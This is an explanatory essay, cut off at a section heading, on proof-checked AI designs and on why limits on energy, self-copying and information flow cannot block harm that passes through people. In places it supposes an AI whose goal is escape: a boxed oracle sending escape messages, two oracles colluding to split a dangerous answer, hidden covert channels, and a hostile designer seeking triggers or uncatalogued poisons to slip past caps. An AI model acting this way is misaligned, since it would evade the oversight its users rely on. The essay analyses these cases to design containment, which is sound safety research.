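# Harms that reach the world through people and escape physical safety limits on AI designs

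## Proof-checked AI designs and the search for general limits on harm

A proof-checked design is a plan for an artifact, such as a program, a molecule or a machine, that an AI system delivers with a mathematical proof that the artifact meets a stated requirement. A small, separate program checks the proof, and people use the design only if the check succeeds. Researchers in AI safety study this arrangement because it may let people benefit from AI systems that they have no reason to trust. The requirement can describe what the artifact is for, and can also set general limits on what it does physically, such as how much energy it releases or whether it copies itself. Even when every such proof is correct, a design can still lead to harm through what people believe, know, buy or do once it exists.

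### Using a design from an untrusted AI

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists of numbers. They write down the requirement that, for every possible input list, the output contains the same numbers in ascending order. The AI returns the code and a proof in a formal language, where each line must follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A program called the verifier checks the proof line by line, and if any step fails, the person throws the code away. Ordinary testing would run the code on perhaps a few thousand lists, whereas the proof covers every possible list, including any that a hostile designer might have chosen to trigger a planted fault.

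The person has to trust the verifier and the requirement, but does not have to trust the AI or understand the proof. The verifier can be small, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) puts a sufficient checker at a few hundred lines of human-written code. Even a program that short may contain a bug, so programmers have written the core checker for Lean, a widely used language for checking proofs, several times in different programming languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another, as the Hindustan Times explained in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

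George Necula proposed the idea in a 1998 thesis as "proof-carrying code", for proving modest properties such as type safety (roughly, that a program never treats one kind of data as another). Applying it to a superhuman designer is much more ambitious. That proposal grew out of a long argument about whether an AI that only answers questions would be safe.

### From one bit to whole designs

An oracle is an AI system built only to answer questions. One well-known version of the argument is a dialogue between Alice, who has a plan to build an oracle, and Bob, who looks for flaws in it. Alice puts the machine in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link for the answers. Bob points out that the radio signal depends on currents in the machine's transistors, which a clever enough system might learn to exploit. Alice adds three layers of simulation between the AI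 and its hardware. Bob replies that the AI can still manipulate the human who reads the answers. Alice then limits the answer to a few bits and asks only which of two policies is better. Bob objects that an AI with the wrong goals could use even that choice to steer the future.

Alice's last proposal is the Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle. People choose a theorem in advance. The AI tries to prove it from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, the standard foundation of mathematics, and passes its attempt to a verifier. The verifier emits a 1 if the proof is valid and a 0 if it is not, and then a thermite charge destroys it. No one sees the proof. The AI cannot get an unprovable theorem accepted, so it can decide little beyond whether to supply a proof.

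Bob agrees that this might work but complains that it is now useless. Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Bob asks how the answer would protect anyone from a dangerous AI. In his field, the hard part is thinking of the right theorem, so a box that confirms theorems would speed up the work by a few weeks at most.

An oracle becomes much more useful when it outputs the requested object itself. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle*, an online post with twenty suggestions for using a very strong theorem prover, relies on requests of the form "find X such that X has property Y". These requests make the prover a designer, since X can be a chip layout, an encryption scheme or a machine. Millions of bits then leave the box, whereas Alice allowed only one.

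The proof now establishes that X has property Y. Usually many different X have it, and the AI picks one, unless the person words the question so that only one answer qualifies. If someone requests a pump that moves ten litres a minute and lasts twenty years, one of the designs that meet the request may have a casing that sheds toxic dust. The proof for that pump is as valid as the proof for any other, because the request did not mention dust. A commenter on the list raised this problem with one of its twenty suggestions, a chatbot that is provably "helpful, harmless and honest", answering that somebody would first have to formalise what those words mean.

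### World model, safety specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and their co-authors called the general arrangement "guaranteed safe AI" and divided it into three parts, one of which is the verifier.

The sorting program needs only a requirement about inputs and outputs. A requirement about what happens in the world also needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's output affects the world. The proof holds only relative to that model, so errors in the model can make the guarantee wrong. World models can range from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, through causal models audited by human experts, to models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical law. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a property proved over *n* steps holds in reality with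 probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37 per cent, even if the proof itself is correct.

The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects of the output are acceptable. It is built from predicates, which are conditions that a design either meets or fails. Engineers already write these specifications for narrow purposes, such as keeping a robot's chance of collision below some figure. The scale that Dalrymple and colleagues draw up ends with a specification that encodes everything humans might want in every context, but nobody has such a specification.

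The verifier then shows that the design meets the specification in the world the model describes. The strongest result is a formal proof. If a proof can't be obtained, a sound upper bound on the probability of failure also counts as a guarantee in this framework, but a record of passed tests does not.

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) draw the boldest conclusion from this line of work, that proof can constrain even an AI far smarter than its users. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible. Their plan builds the verifier into hardware. Computer chips would run only code that carries a proof of compliance, and DNA synthesisers and drones would act only after checking that the action obeys their rules. They say such a chip could no more run forbidden code than our universe could contain a perpetual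 motion machine. Under this plan, a terrorist group that wanted to make and spread an engineered virus would be blocked at every stage, from the AI that designs the molecule to the drone that disperses it.

The claim is logically sound if the hardware matches its formal description. But the guarantee covers only what someone has chosen to make impossible, so a synthesiser that provably never makes any sequence on a list of pathogens may still make a pathogen missing from the list. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep writing the requirements, with AI assistance. They postpone the question of how to formally specify "don't drive humanity extinct" and start with easier goals, such as a computer that nobody can access without valid credentials.

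### Where proof and specification stand in 2026

The main difficulty no longer lies in generating code and proofs, the two steps that Tegmark and Omohundro counted as the really hard ones in 2023. AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of major theorems. In September 2026 OpenAI published its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and formulated the results fully in Lean, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and no human yet fully understands the argument. Two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. They worked on an inert export of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not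 interfere, as Mint reported in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, according to the statement that Slashdot quoted in *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Two independent tools also compared the theorem in the files with the library's existing statement of the Riemann hypothesis, to make sure that it was not a weaker claim, as the International Business Times described in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A proof that a machine does no harm could not be checked against the library in this way, because the library has no formal statement of that claim.

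The same shift has reshaped the British government's main effort in this area, Safeguarded AI, which the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs with £59 million. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) set out two beliefs behind the programme, that testing would not be reliable enough to certify powerful AI and that researchers would eventually be able to build auditable models of the physical phenomena and "social affordances" on which human flourishing depends. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through "gatekeepers" that verify its output. In April 2025 nine teams began developing safety guarantees for particular sectors. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes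 one project, on AI that coordinates electric vehicles, heat pumps and home batteries on the power grid.

Then general AI models improved faster than the programme had expected. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the agency had cancelled the track for training specialised models because ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the needed abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for modelling and verification. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical infrastructure. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might stay out of open circulation. Guarded access is less useful when people can get such AI without the safeguards.

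Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and puts cybersecurity first. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 sought some teams to build verified security components and others to attack them. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Cybersecurity is an urgent problem, and people can often write down its requirements. In other fields, writing down the requirements is the bottleneck. As the search for proofs scales up, Ammann writes, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and the programme now funds research on how people can write and audit these.

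### Why limits that hold for any design are attractive

A safety specification for a familiar product can draw on a record of past failures, though those failures may have done serious harm. By the figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before a better theory of structures brought the rate below 0.4 per cent. An oracle may return a kind of artifact that nobody has built before, so there would be no such record to draw on.

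Inspecting the artifact more closely does not solve this, because much of what makes a thing harmful lies outside it. Whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Whether advice does damage depends on the listener's circumstances. The word "harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases. Any list of harms also becomes less reliable once an AI searches for designs that avoid everything on it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A ban on five hundred known poisons works tolerably well for chemists who mean no harm. But a powerful search for molecules that do a job and avoid those five hundred may well end at a poison that nobody has catalogued, and a hostile AI would deliberately search for one.

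A physical limit is a predicate stated only in physical or information-theoretic quantities, such as energy, number of copies or bits. The same limit is meant to hold for any design, whether a pump, a drug or a chip. An explosion needs energy, an artificial plague needs copies, and a machine that smuggles out a hostile program needs to transmit bits. Someone who caps these quantities does not have to foresee the particular explosion or plague. Stating a cap requires no theory of harm, although each cap needs a careful definition of what to count, over what period and across what boundary. An early example, from the list of uses for a proof oracle, is a nanobot that provably turns a fixed amount of matter into diamond and then stops.

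Dalrymple and colleagues call a predicate "conservative" if it aims to be sufficient for safety without being necessary. Its users accept that it will reject some harmless designs. A strict energy cap, for instance, rules out power stations, but that may be acceptable because it also rules out bombs. The trade-off is worthwhile only if the designs that pass really are safe.

### Harm that passes through people

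Human-routed harm is harm that a design causes only because it changes how some person acts. A leaflet, for example, can start a riot, but nothing would happen if everyone ignored it. The leaflet releases almost no energy when someone reads it, does not copy itself, and contains only a few thousand bits of text.

Tegmark and Omohundro partly account for harms that AI causes through people. In their bioterrorism scenario, persuasive bots cannot flood the media because each account would need a proof that a human is behind it. This requirement checks only the sender, so a person who has read and believed a bot's message elsewhere can still pass it on.

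Human-routed harm can happen in four ways. In persuasion, a text, image or conversation changes what people believe or want, and they act on it in ways that harm themselves or others. Enabling information is correct knowledge that lets a person do damage they couldn't do before. Harm occurs through markets when so many people buy or adopt an invention that others lose their livelihoods or security, even though every unit works perfectly. Misuse of devices occurs when a product works exactly as specified but encourages its owners to use it dangerously.

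## What limits on energy, self-copying and information flow can guarantee

Proving "little energy", "no runaway copying" or "no hidden signals" requires an exact definition of each quantity and a way to bound it. Engineers and theorists have done some of this work for robots, molecular machines and computer programs.

### Stored energy and the rate of release

Let *S*(*t*) be the energy that a device could still give to its surroundings at time *t*, and let *W*(*t*) be the energy it has already given out. The device meets the energy limit if, in every course of events that the world model allows,

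*S*(*t*) ≤ *E* and d*W*/d*t* ≤ *P* at every time *t*,

where *E* is a cap in joules and *P* is a cap in watts. The rate needs its own cap because a slow release and a sudden one have very different effects. A kilogram of butter holds about seven times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT releases, but a person burns the butter over several days.

The word "could" in the definition of *S* has to cover only energy that some process could actually release, for example from spinning parts, compressed springs, batteries, chemical reactions or fission. By Einstein's formula, every kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, roughly what 20 million tonnes of TNT would release, so a limit that counted all of it would rule out even an object as small as a teaspoon. The list of processes comes from the world model, so the proof doesn't account for energy from any reaction the model omits. Tegmark and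 Omohundro list a broader version of this problem as an open challenge: how to bound the error from approximating a physical system as a computation, and how to turn that into practical bounds on behaviour.

The best-developed precedent comes from robots that work beside people without a fence. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization limited the force and pressure such a robot may apply to a person, in its technical specification ISO/TS 15066. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct how engineers derive a cap on the robot's speed and energy from the force a person can tolerate.

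The calculation treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has effective mass *M*, the body part has effective mass *m*, and the spring, of stiffness *k*, stands for the skin and muscle. The robot arrives at speed *v*. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, and at that moment it holds ½*μv*² of energy, where *μ* = *Mm*/(*M* + *m*). A spring that pushes back with force *F* holds *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within *F*:

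*v* = *F*/√(*μk*).

ISO gives the forearm an effective mass of 2 kg, because part of the upper arm and shoulder recoils with it. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists a stiffness of 40 newtons per millimetre and a force limit of 160 newtons for sustained contact, or twice that for a brief knock. A robot with an effective mass of 10 kg may then hit a free forearm at up to about 1.24 metres per second. If the arm is against a table and cannot recoil, *μ* rises to the robot's full 10 kg and the sustained limit applies, so the safe speed falls to about 0.25 metres per second. The permitted kinetic energy drops from 7.7 joules to 0.32, so the right cap for the same robot depends on whether there is a table nearby.

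The 160-newton figure cannot be derived from mechanics. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 points of the body in 100 adults and recorded when the feeling of pressure turned into pain. The pressure limits are the third quartile of those thresholds, the level at which about three in four subjects had begun to feel pain. The force limits are based on a review of 180 publications about injuries, and the doubling for brief knocks comes from older literature. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes later impact experiments that let the insurers' research institute check these estimates against measured values. ISO expected revisions from the start and noted in its specification, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), that the values would probably change.

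A controller can prove that a machine stays within such limits. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes one that does this while the robot moves. In every control cycle, it computes the whole region that each part of a person's body and each robot link could reach in the next moments. Where a body region and a link region overlap, it works out whether the link could trap the person, and checks that the link's kinetic energy would stay below the threshold for that body part and kind of contact. The robot makes its next move only if both the move and a full stop after it pass this check. Otherwise, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed.

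The guarantee that Thumm and colleagues proved assumes that nobody's hand or head approaches the robot faster than 1.6 metres per second, that sensors locate everyone within a known error, and that nobody actively pushes into a painful contact. It does not cover someone who lunges at the arm.

Their controller is software, so the guarantee holds only while it runs as written. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that no written specification can capture harm completely and that limits on speed, force and operational reach should be built into the hardware. Young compares such limits to a circuit breaker, which trips at a certain current whatever the software does. For example, a motor could be too weak to push with more than 50 newtons, and an inspector could confirm this by examining the motor and gears without reading the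 program that drives them. This would suit a design from an untrusted AI, because a fault planted in the program could not make the motor exceed the limit. So far Young offers a conceptual framework, and mapping which safety parameters of existing robots can be physically verified remains future work.

If a correct proof shows that a device can never hold more than 100 joules, counting the energy it could release by any process, then the device cannot cause a kilojoule explosion from its own store, however clever its designer was. A cap on power also protects against sudden bursts. Zanella and colleagues describe a method in which every movement draws on a virtual "energy tank" inside the controller, and a later refinement adds valves that limit how fast energy can leave. They warn that if the tank holds a huge but finite amount of energy, a formal proof of stability still holds even though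 the robot may strike dangerously hard.

But some physical harms need very little energy. Zanella and colleagues note that a needle causes sharp pain because it concentrates its energy on a tiny area, while a foam ball delivering the same energy causes little or none. Pressure limits deal with part of this problem, but Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which edged tools damaged trapped skin at loads within ISO's limits. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* quotes Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots, who asked at a 2016 robot safety conference whether a force-limited robot is acceptable if it handles a knife. In the 2025 edition of its main standard for robot installations, ISO stopped treating any robot as collaborative in itself. Engineers can now validate only a particular application, including the tool and the workpiece.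 Robot safety, the field with the most experience of energy limits, has therefore moved away from certifying a machine without regard to its use. The standard also does not cover hazards such as acids, molten metal, ionising radiation and explosive surroundings (ISO, 2025).

A device can also trigger the release of energy that it never held. A match gives out about a thousand joules but can start a forest fire, and a limit on *S* does not cover the energy stored in the trees. To cover it, the proof would have to bound all the energy released because of the device, and the world model would have to describe every fuel, dam and loaded spring that the device might come near.

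### Copies made without human help

For self-copying, the useful quantity is the expected number of working copies that one unit makes in its lifetime without parts that people supply for the purpose. Call it *R*. Epidemiologists use the same kind of number for infections. Since *R* depends on where the unit is, the limit has to hold in every environment *e* that a unit could reach:

*R*(*e*) ≤ *r* for some fixed *r* < 1.

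Limiting the average number of copies a unit makes across environments would not be enough. A unit that fails to copy itself almost everywhere but makes three copies in warm salt water would have a low average and could still spread through the sea.

If *N* units escape and each makes *R* copies on average, the expected size of generation *n* is *NRⁿ*. When *R* is close to 1, small differences in *R* have a large effect on the size of later generations, as the figures for 1,000 escaped units show.

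| Generation | Expected units if *R* = 0.9 | Expected units if *R* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 349 | 2,594 |
| 50 | 5 | about 117,000 |
| 100 | 0.03 | about 13.8 million |

With *R* = 0.9, the expected total over all generations is *N*/(1 − *R*), or 10,000 units including the original thousand. If *R* is 1.1, the number of units keeps growing until they run out of material or something else stops them.

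A small trial could easily miss this difference. Suppose the number of copies each unit makes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent chance events, with a mean of 1.1. A line that starts from a single unit then dies out by chance about 82 per cent of the time. Someone who released one unit as a test would usually see its line die out, while a release of a thousand would almost certainly keep multiplying, and a proof about *R* covers both cases.

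Concern about such machines goes back to Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, in which he warned that tough artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones and destroy the biosphere within days. In February 1999 Drexler took part in a workshop in Monterey that led the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to produce guidelines for developing the technology responsibly. The June 2000 draft requires that artificial replicators be unable to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. In the notation above, *R* must be zero everywhere outside the factory, which is stricter than *R* < 1. Molecular replicators did not exist at the time, so there were no real designs to check against the guidelines.

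Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle described a way to meet the stricter requirement in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). In their preferred "broadcast architecture", a central computer transmits each building step to the molecular machines, which carry no instructions of their own. A machine that drifts out of range still has its tools but no longer receives instructions for using them. Biologists use a comparable safeguard when they breed dangerous bacteria to need a rare chemical that is absent outside the laboratory. Tegmark and Omohundro mention this safeguard as a model for an AI off-switch. Proving that either safeguard works requires proving that the outside world contains no substitute for the broadcast or the chemical.

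Freitas and Merkle also require that a design be incapable of natural evolution. In the example, a thousand escaped units with *R* = 0.9 make about 9,000 copies before they die out. If one copy in 10,000 is a faulty variant with *R* = 1.1, and variants pass on the fault, there is a roughly 15 per cent chance that a variant will arise and keep spreading. The proof therefore has to cover imperfect copies as well as exact ones.

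A limit on self-copying must also define what counts as a copy and which parts count as supplied by people. Viruses reproduce with the machinery of the cells they infect, as the National Academies' *Build a Synthetic Self-Replicator* points out, so a rule against devices that contain everything needed for their own replication would permit viruses. Computer worms spread on machines that people built, so the exemption for parts supplied by people can safely cover only those that someone deliberately provides for making that copy. The limit also has to count all descendants that can go on building, because two machines can build each other without either copying itself.

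This limit excludes few useful products, because most have no reason to copy themselves. For example, a factory can make a medical nanodevice that a doctor injects and later removes. Freitas and Merkle expect such a device to be simpler, smaller and more efficient than one that also has to replicate. A correct proof of the limit rules out the runaway growth that Drexler feared, but it does not restrict how much damage each unit does or how many units people make.

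### Bits that leave the device

A limit on information flow uses a quantity that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. Let *X* be what a sender puts into a channel and *Y* what a receiver observes. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the average amount, in bits, by which seeing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. The capacity of the channel is the largest value that any way of choosing *X* can achieve:

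*C* = max *I*(*X*; *Y*).

If a device can send any one of *N* signals and the receiver can always tell them apart, the capacity is log₂ *N* bits per signal. Under a limit of *B* bits, all the device's channels together must carry no more than *B* bits over the stated period.

Such a cap rules out smuggling large amounts of data. At one bit per second, a one-terabyte program would take about 250,000 years to transmit. But 10 kilobytes would take less than a day, and a short program can sometimes download a longer one. The cap must therefore be low enough, or the period short enough, to stop the particular threat.

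Sometimes the right number of bits is zero. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer formulated this requirement in 1982 under the name noninterference. Suppose that a hospital pump stores confidential patient data *h*, receives public commands *l*, and shows a status display *O*(*h*, *l*) that any visitor can read. The pump satisfies noninterference if

*O*(*h*, *l*) = *O*(*h*′, *l*) for all *h*, *h*′ and *l*.

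A proof shows that a visitor could not tell apart any two runs of the pump that receive the same commands but store different patient data. Since the display is the same for all possible data, the capacity from the data to the display is zero. This rules out every code that a designer could have hidden in the display, including codes that no inspector would recognise.

Many useful devices have to let a secret affect what they visibly do. A lock with a secret four-digit code, for example, must respond differently when someone types the correct code. A capacity bound, which limits how much information can leak, suits such devices better. If the lock can only open or stay shut, each attempt reveals at most one bit.

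Both kinds of proof cover only the outputs in the world model. If the lock checks the digits one by one and stops at the first mistake, its response time reveals how many were right, and a proof whose model leaves out timing won't rule out this leak. Heat, sound and power consumption can also leak information. Inputs can be missing from the model too. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack in which someone adds a tiny hidden capacitor to a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which opens a back door once it is full. A proof based on the chip's logic diagram would not reveal the back door, because the diagram doesn't include the capacitor. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest protected manufacturing and designs that are easier to inspect.

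### A list of answers that people check first

An oracle can affect the world outside its box through its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, its main goal is to escape, and at least one possible message would get its readers to release it. The paper's "low-bandwidth oracle" can choose only from a list *L* that people have written beforehand. If the list has *N* entries, the answer carries at most log₂ *N* bits, and people can examine every entry before they switch the oracle on. The oracle cannot send an escape message that is not on the list.

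In one example, an oracle is given a list of *N* companies on a stock exchange and must name the one whose shares will do best over the next week. After the week, its reward is (*N* − *r*)/(*N* − 1), where *r* is the rank of the company it chose, so the best company earns 1 and the worst earns 0. The oracle must care only about the reward for its current answer, because an oracle that planned across many questions could give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together.

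Armstrong and O'Rourke show how this can go wrong even with separate oracles. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits but want the answer to a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. Each oracle chooses from 32 safe entries, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations. If people can confirm the first half and reward the first oracle before they start the second, the arrangement is sound. Otherwise, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, expecting to share the gain from escaping.

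Answers must be short because people have to check every entry on the list. At one entry a minute, checking the 1,024 entries for a 10-bit answer takes about 17 hours. A 20-bit answer requires two years of continuous checking, and a 30-bit answer about two thousand. The design of a machine can run to millions of bits, so no one could list all the possible designs in advance. Automatic checks could cover more entries, but they would need a formal criterion of safety, which the list was supposed to replace. The low-bandwidth oracle is most useful when people already have a few candidate plans and want to know which is best. It limits the message but does not restrict what people do because of it.

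Longer answers also give the AI more choice. If a million designs meet a requirement, an AI that knows this can encode about 20 bits of its own information in which one it picks. People can close this channel by asking for the first qualifying design in a fixed order, so that only one answer is correct. This makes the proof much harder, because the AI has to show that every earlier design fails.

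### Using the limits together

The limits are more effective in combination. If 1,000 units escape, each holds at most 100 joules and *R* is 0.9, the expected energy stored in all the units that will ever exist is at most a million joules, about the energy released by a quarter of a kilogram of TNT. Without the copying limit, the energy limit on each unit puts no bound on the total. The copying limit may in turn depend on a limit on incoming information, because a machine with the broadcast architecture stays unable to copy itself only if nobody else can send it building instructions.

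Some physical harms pass all three limits. Chlorofluorocarbons, once the standard refrigerants, do not burn or explode, do not copy themselves and carry no message. In the stratosphere, sunlight splits off their chlorine atoms, and a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Excluding such a substance would require a predicate about the chemistry of the upper atmosphere, which people could write only after discovering the danger.

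## Why harmless and harmful outputs can have the same measurements

Chlorofluorocarbons satisfy all three limits because none of them covers ozone, and a fourth limit could exclude them. Harm that reaches the world through people is harder to exclude this way. Two outputs can have the same energy, self-copying and information flow but lead people to do opposite things, so any limit on those quantities must either allow both outputs or exclude both.

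### A proof in one line

Write *m*(*d*) for the measurements of a design *d*: the energy it holds and can release, the copies it makes without human help, and the bits it passes out. A limit *L* sorts designs into those that pass and those that fail. It depends on a design only through the measurements if there is some function *f* such that

*L*(*d*) = *f*(*m*(*d*)) for every design *d*.

An energy cap has this form, because *f* only has to compare one of the measurements with a fixed number of joules. Now take two designs with equal measurements, so that *m*(*d*₁) = *m*(*d*₂). Then

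*L*(*d*₁) = *f*(*m*(*d*₁)) = *f*(*m*(*d*₂)) = *L*(*d*₂),

and the limit passes both designs or fails both. If *d*₁ is harmless and *d*₂ is harmful, the limit either lets the harmful design through or rejects the harmless one.

The proof holds for any *f*, including one that combines three caps, trades one quantity off against another, or is a neural network trained on a million past accidents. A better verifier would not help, because both designs do have the measurements that their proofs establish.

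People who use a conservative limit accept the loss of some harmless designs, so they could reject both a harmful design and a harmless one with the same measurements. This works when few useful designs share their measurements with a harmful one. For text, it would reject far too many harmless outputs. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10²⁸⁶³ different pages of 2,000 characters. They are all the same length, so rejecting that length to exclude ransom notes would also exclude recipes.

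### Two notes to a demolition crew

Suppose a demolition crew has placed its charges in an office block and is waiting outside, unaware that several dozen people are still in the building. The crew chief asks an oracle with access to the building's cameras whether to fire. The oracle replies on a slip of paper that reads either "GO" or "NO". The chief presses the button if it reads "GO", and the crew waits if it reads "NO".

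Either slip releases about 15,000 joules per gram when it burns, and neither can copy itself. The oracle chooses between two words, so its channel to the crew has a capacity of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Capacity depends on the whole set of messages the oracle might send, so it is the same whichever word is on the slip.

No setting of the three limits allows one note and blocks the other. Neither note makes any copies, so even the strictest copying cap allows both. An energy cap below 15,000 joules blocks both, but the oracle could then speak either word through a loudspeaker, which takes only about ten millionths of a joule of sound. To block "GO" in every medium, the cap would have to be lower than the energy of the faintest signal the crew could notice, which would also stop every other answer from reaching them.

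A cap of one bit or more passes both notes. At zero bits, the oracle has to give the same output whatever the cameras show, so its output answers nothing. A cap between zero and one makes the channel unreliable. If the crew receives the wrong word with probability *p*, the capacity is

*C* = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

A cap of half a bit corresponds to an error rate of about 11 per cent. "GO" would still arrive correctly about 89 per cent of the time, and about one "NO" in nine would arrive as "GO". A useful answer has to distinguish at least two possibilities, and the note distinguishes exactly two, so a cap strict enough to stop both notes would stop every useful answer.

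Another measure of information, the "surprise" of a single message, does give the two words different values. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes it as −log₂ of the message's probability. If the crew expects "GO" nine times out of ten, then "GO" carries 0.15 bits of surprise and "NO" carries 3.3. A one-bit cap on surprise would block the warning and allow the order to fire. If the crew expected a delay instead, the values would be reversed. Surprise measures how unexpected a message is, which has no fixed connection with harm.

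Harm depends on the circumstances in which someone reads a note as well as on the note itself, so a limit that examines only the note, in however much detail, gives the same result whether or not the note is harmful in those circumstances. A sufficiently detailed measurement could tell the two slips apart, because G and N have different shapes. The proof would then not apply, and a limit could ban ink in the shape of "GO". But that limit would still ban the "GO" slip once everyone has left the building, when it is harmless. It would also allow "NO" when another crew asks its oracle whether anyone is still inside, and there "NO" is the answer that leads to the explosion.

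Requiring safety in all circumstances at once doesn't help. At the top of their scale of world models, Dalrymple and colleagues place an approach that uses no world model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world. Both words fail that requirement, because each brings down an occupied building in some possible world.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about public advice. In one of its examples, a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and two players each search one place. A player who finds the treasure alone keeps all of it, and two who find it together split it. Without advice, each player expects to get half. If an AI reveals the location only to the "defender", the player it wants to help, the defender's expected share rises to three quarters. If the other player, the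 "attacker", also sees the same one-bit message, each player's expected share returns to half.

Their main theorem concerns contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss and the players may need help to compute their best strategies. If public advice always lets the defender find the best defence, an attacker with at least equal computing ability can use it to work out the best attack. An AI that knows who is reading can avoid helping the attacker. In some games, a carefully chosen partial answer also helps only the defender. Neither method works for a physical limit, because measurements of energy, copies and bits contain no information about the reader or the subject of the message.

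### A trigger supplies almost none of the energy

A tonne of TNT releases about 4.2 gigajoules when it explodes. If the crew has placed that much in the building, the explosion releases about 400 trillion times the energy of the spoken word that started it. A cap on the message's energy does not limit the energy of the explosion, just as a cap on a match's energy does not limit the forest fire it starts.

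Robert Mayer, a German physician and one of the discoverers of the conservation of energy, wrote about this kind of cause in an 1876 essay, translated into Portuguese as *Sobre a Deflagração*. Decades earlier, he had argued that a cause equals its effect, in the sense that a given amount of motion produces an equivalent amount of heat. In the essay, he explained that triggers work differently. Hydrogen and oxygen can sit together without reacting until a spark sets them off, and a light press of a finger fires a gun. In such cases, the cause has no quantitative relation to the effect and is usually tiny.

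An engineer can calculate whether a particular spark will ignite a particular gas, so Mayer went too far in concluding that triggering lies outside mathematics altogether. But the calculation requires facts about the gas, and nobody can work out the size of the explosion from the spark's energy alone.

Mayer also observed that triggers tempt people because people like to get the largest effect from the smallest means. As a boy, Mayer spent free afternoons at a sawmill, pressing a lever to open the sluice gate and start the machinery. The essay traces arson and the derailing of trains with boulders to the same desire. Mayer expected that if one person could blow up the Earth like a keg of dynamite, someone would always be willing to do it, even if it killed them. A hostile AI designing under an energy cap would have a more practical reason to look for triggers, since they need the least energy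 to cause a large release, which helps the design stay within the cap.

*Cause or Trigger?* (Hlaváčková-Schindler, Wöß and colleagues, 2025) keeps Mayer's distinction. It separates the cause that supplies the energy for an effect from the trigger, which has less energy and releases what is already there. One of its examples is a button that sets off a remote explosion. Pressing the button starts a long chain of events, and each event before the explosion involves far less energy than the explosive holds. According to the paper, some philosophers recognise only the supplier of energy as a cause. On that view, the charges caused the explosion and the note did not. An energy limit on the note in effect adopts the same view, even though the people in the building would have survived if the note had read "NO".

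### Readers as copiers

A sheet of text makes no copies of itself anywhere, so its *R* is zero. Readers can copy it, but those copies don't count toward the limit on self-copying, because readers deliberately provide the paper and the effort.

The same chain letter can spread widely or die out, depending on how many readers comply. Suppose it asks each recipient to send it on to five new people. If 30 per cent comply, each letter leads to 1.5 more on average, and starting from 100 letters, the twentieth generation has an expected 333,000. If only 15 per cent comply, each letter leads to 0.75 more on average, and the expected total over all generations is 400, including the first 100.

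If the exemption for human help were dropped, the limit would count these copies. It could then stop the chain letter, but it would also stop any recipe that people like enough to share, and it would still allow the "GO" note, which needs only one reader. How widely people copy a text is a poor guide to whether it does harm. The person writing the proof would also have to establish how many readers would share the text, which cannot be measured from the sheet of paper.

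### How much one bit can decide
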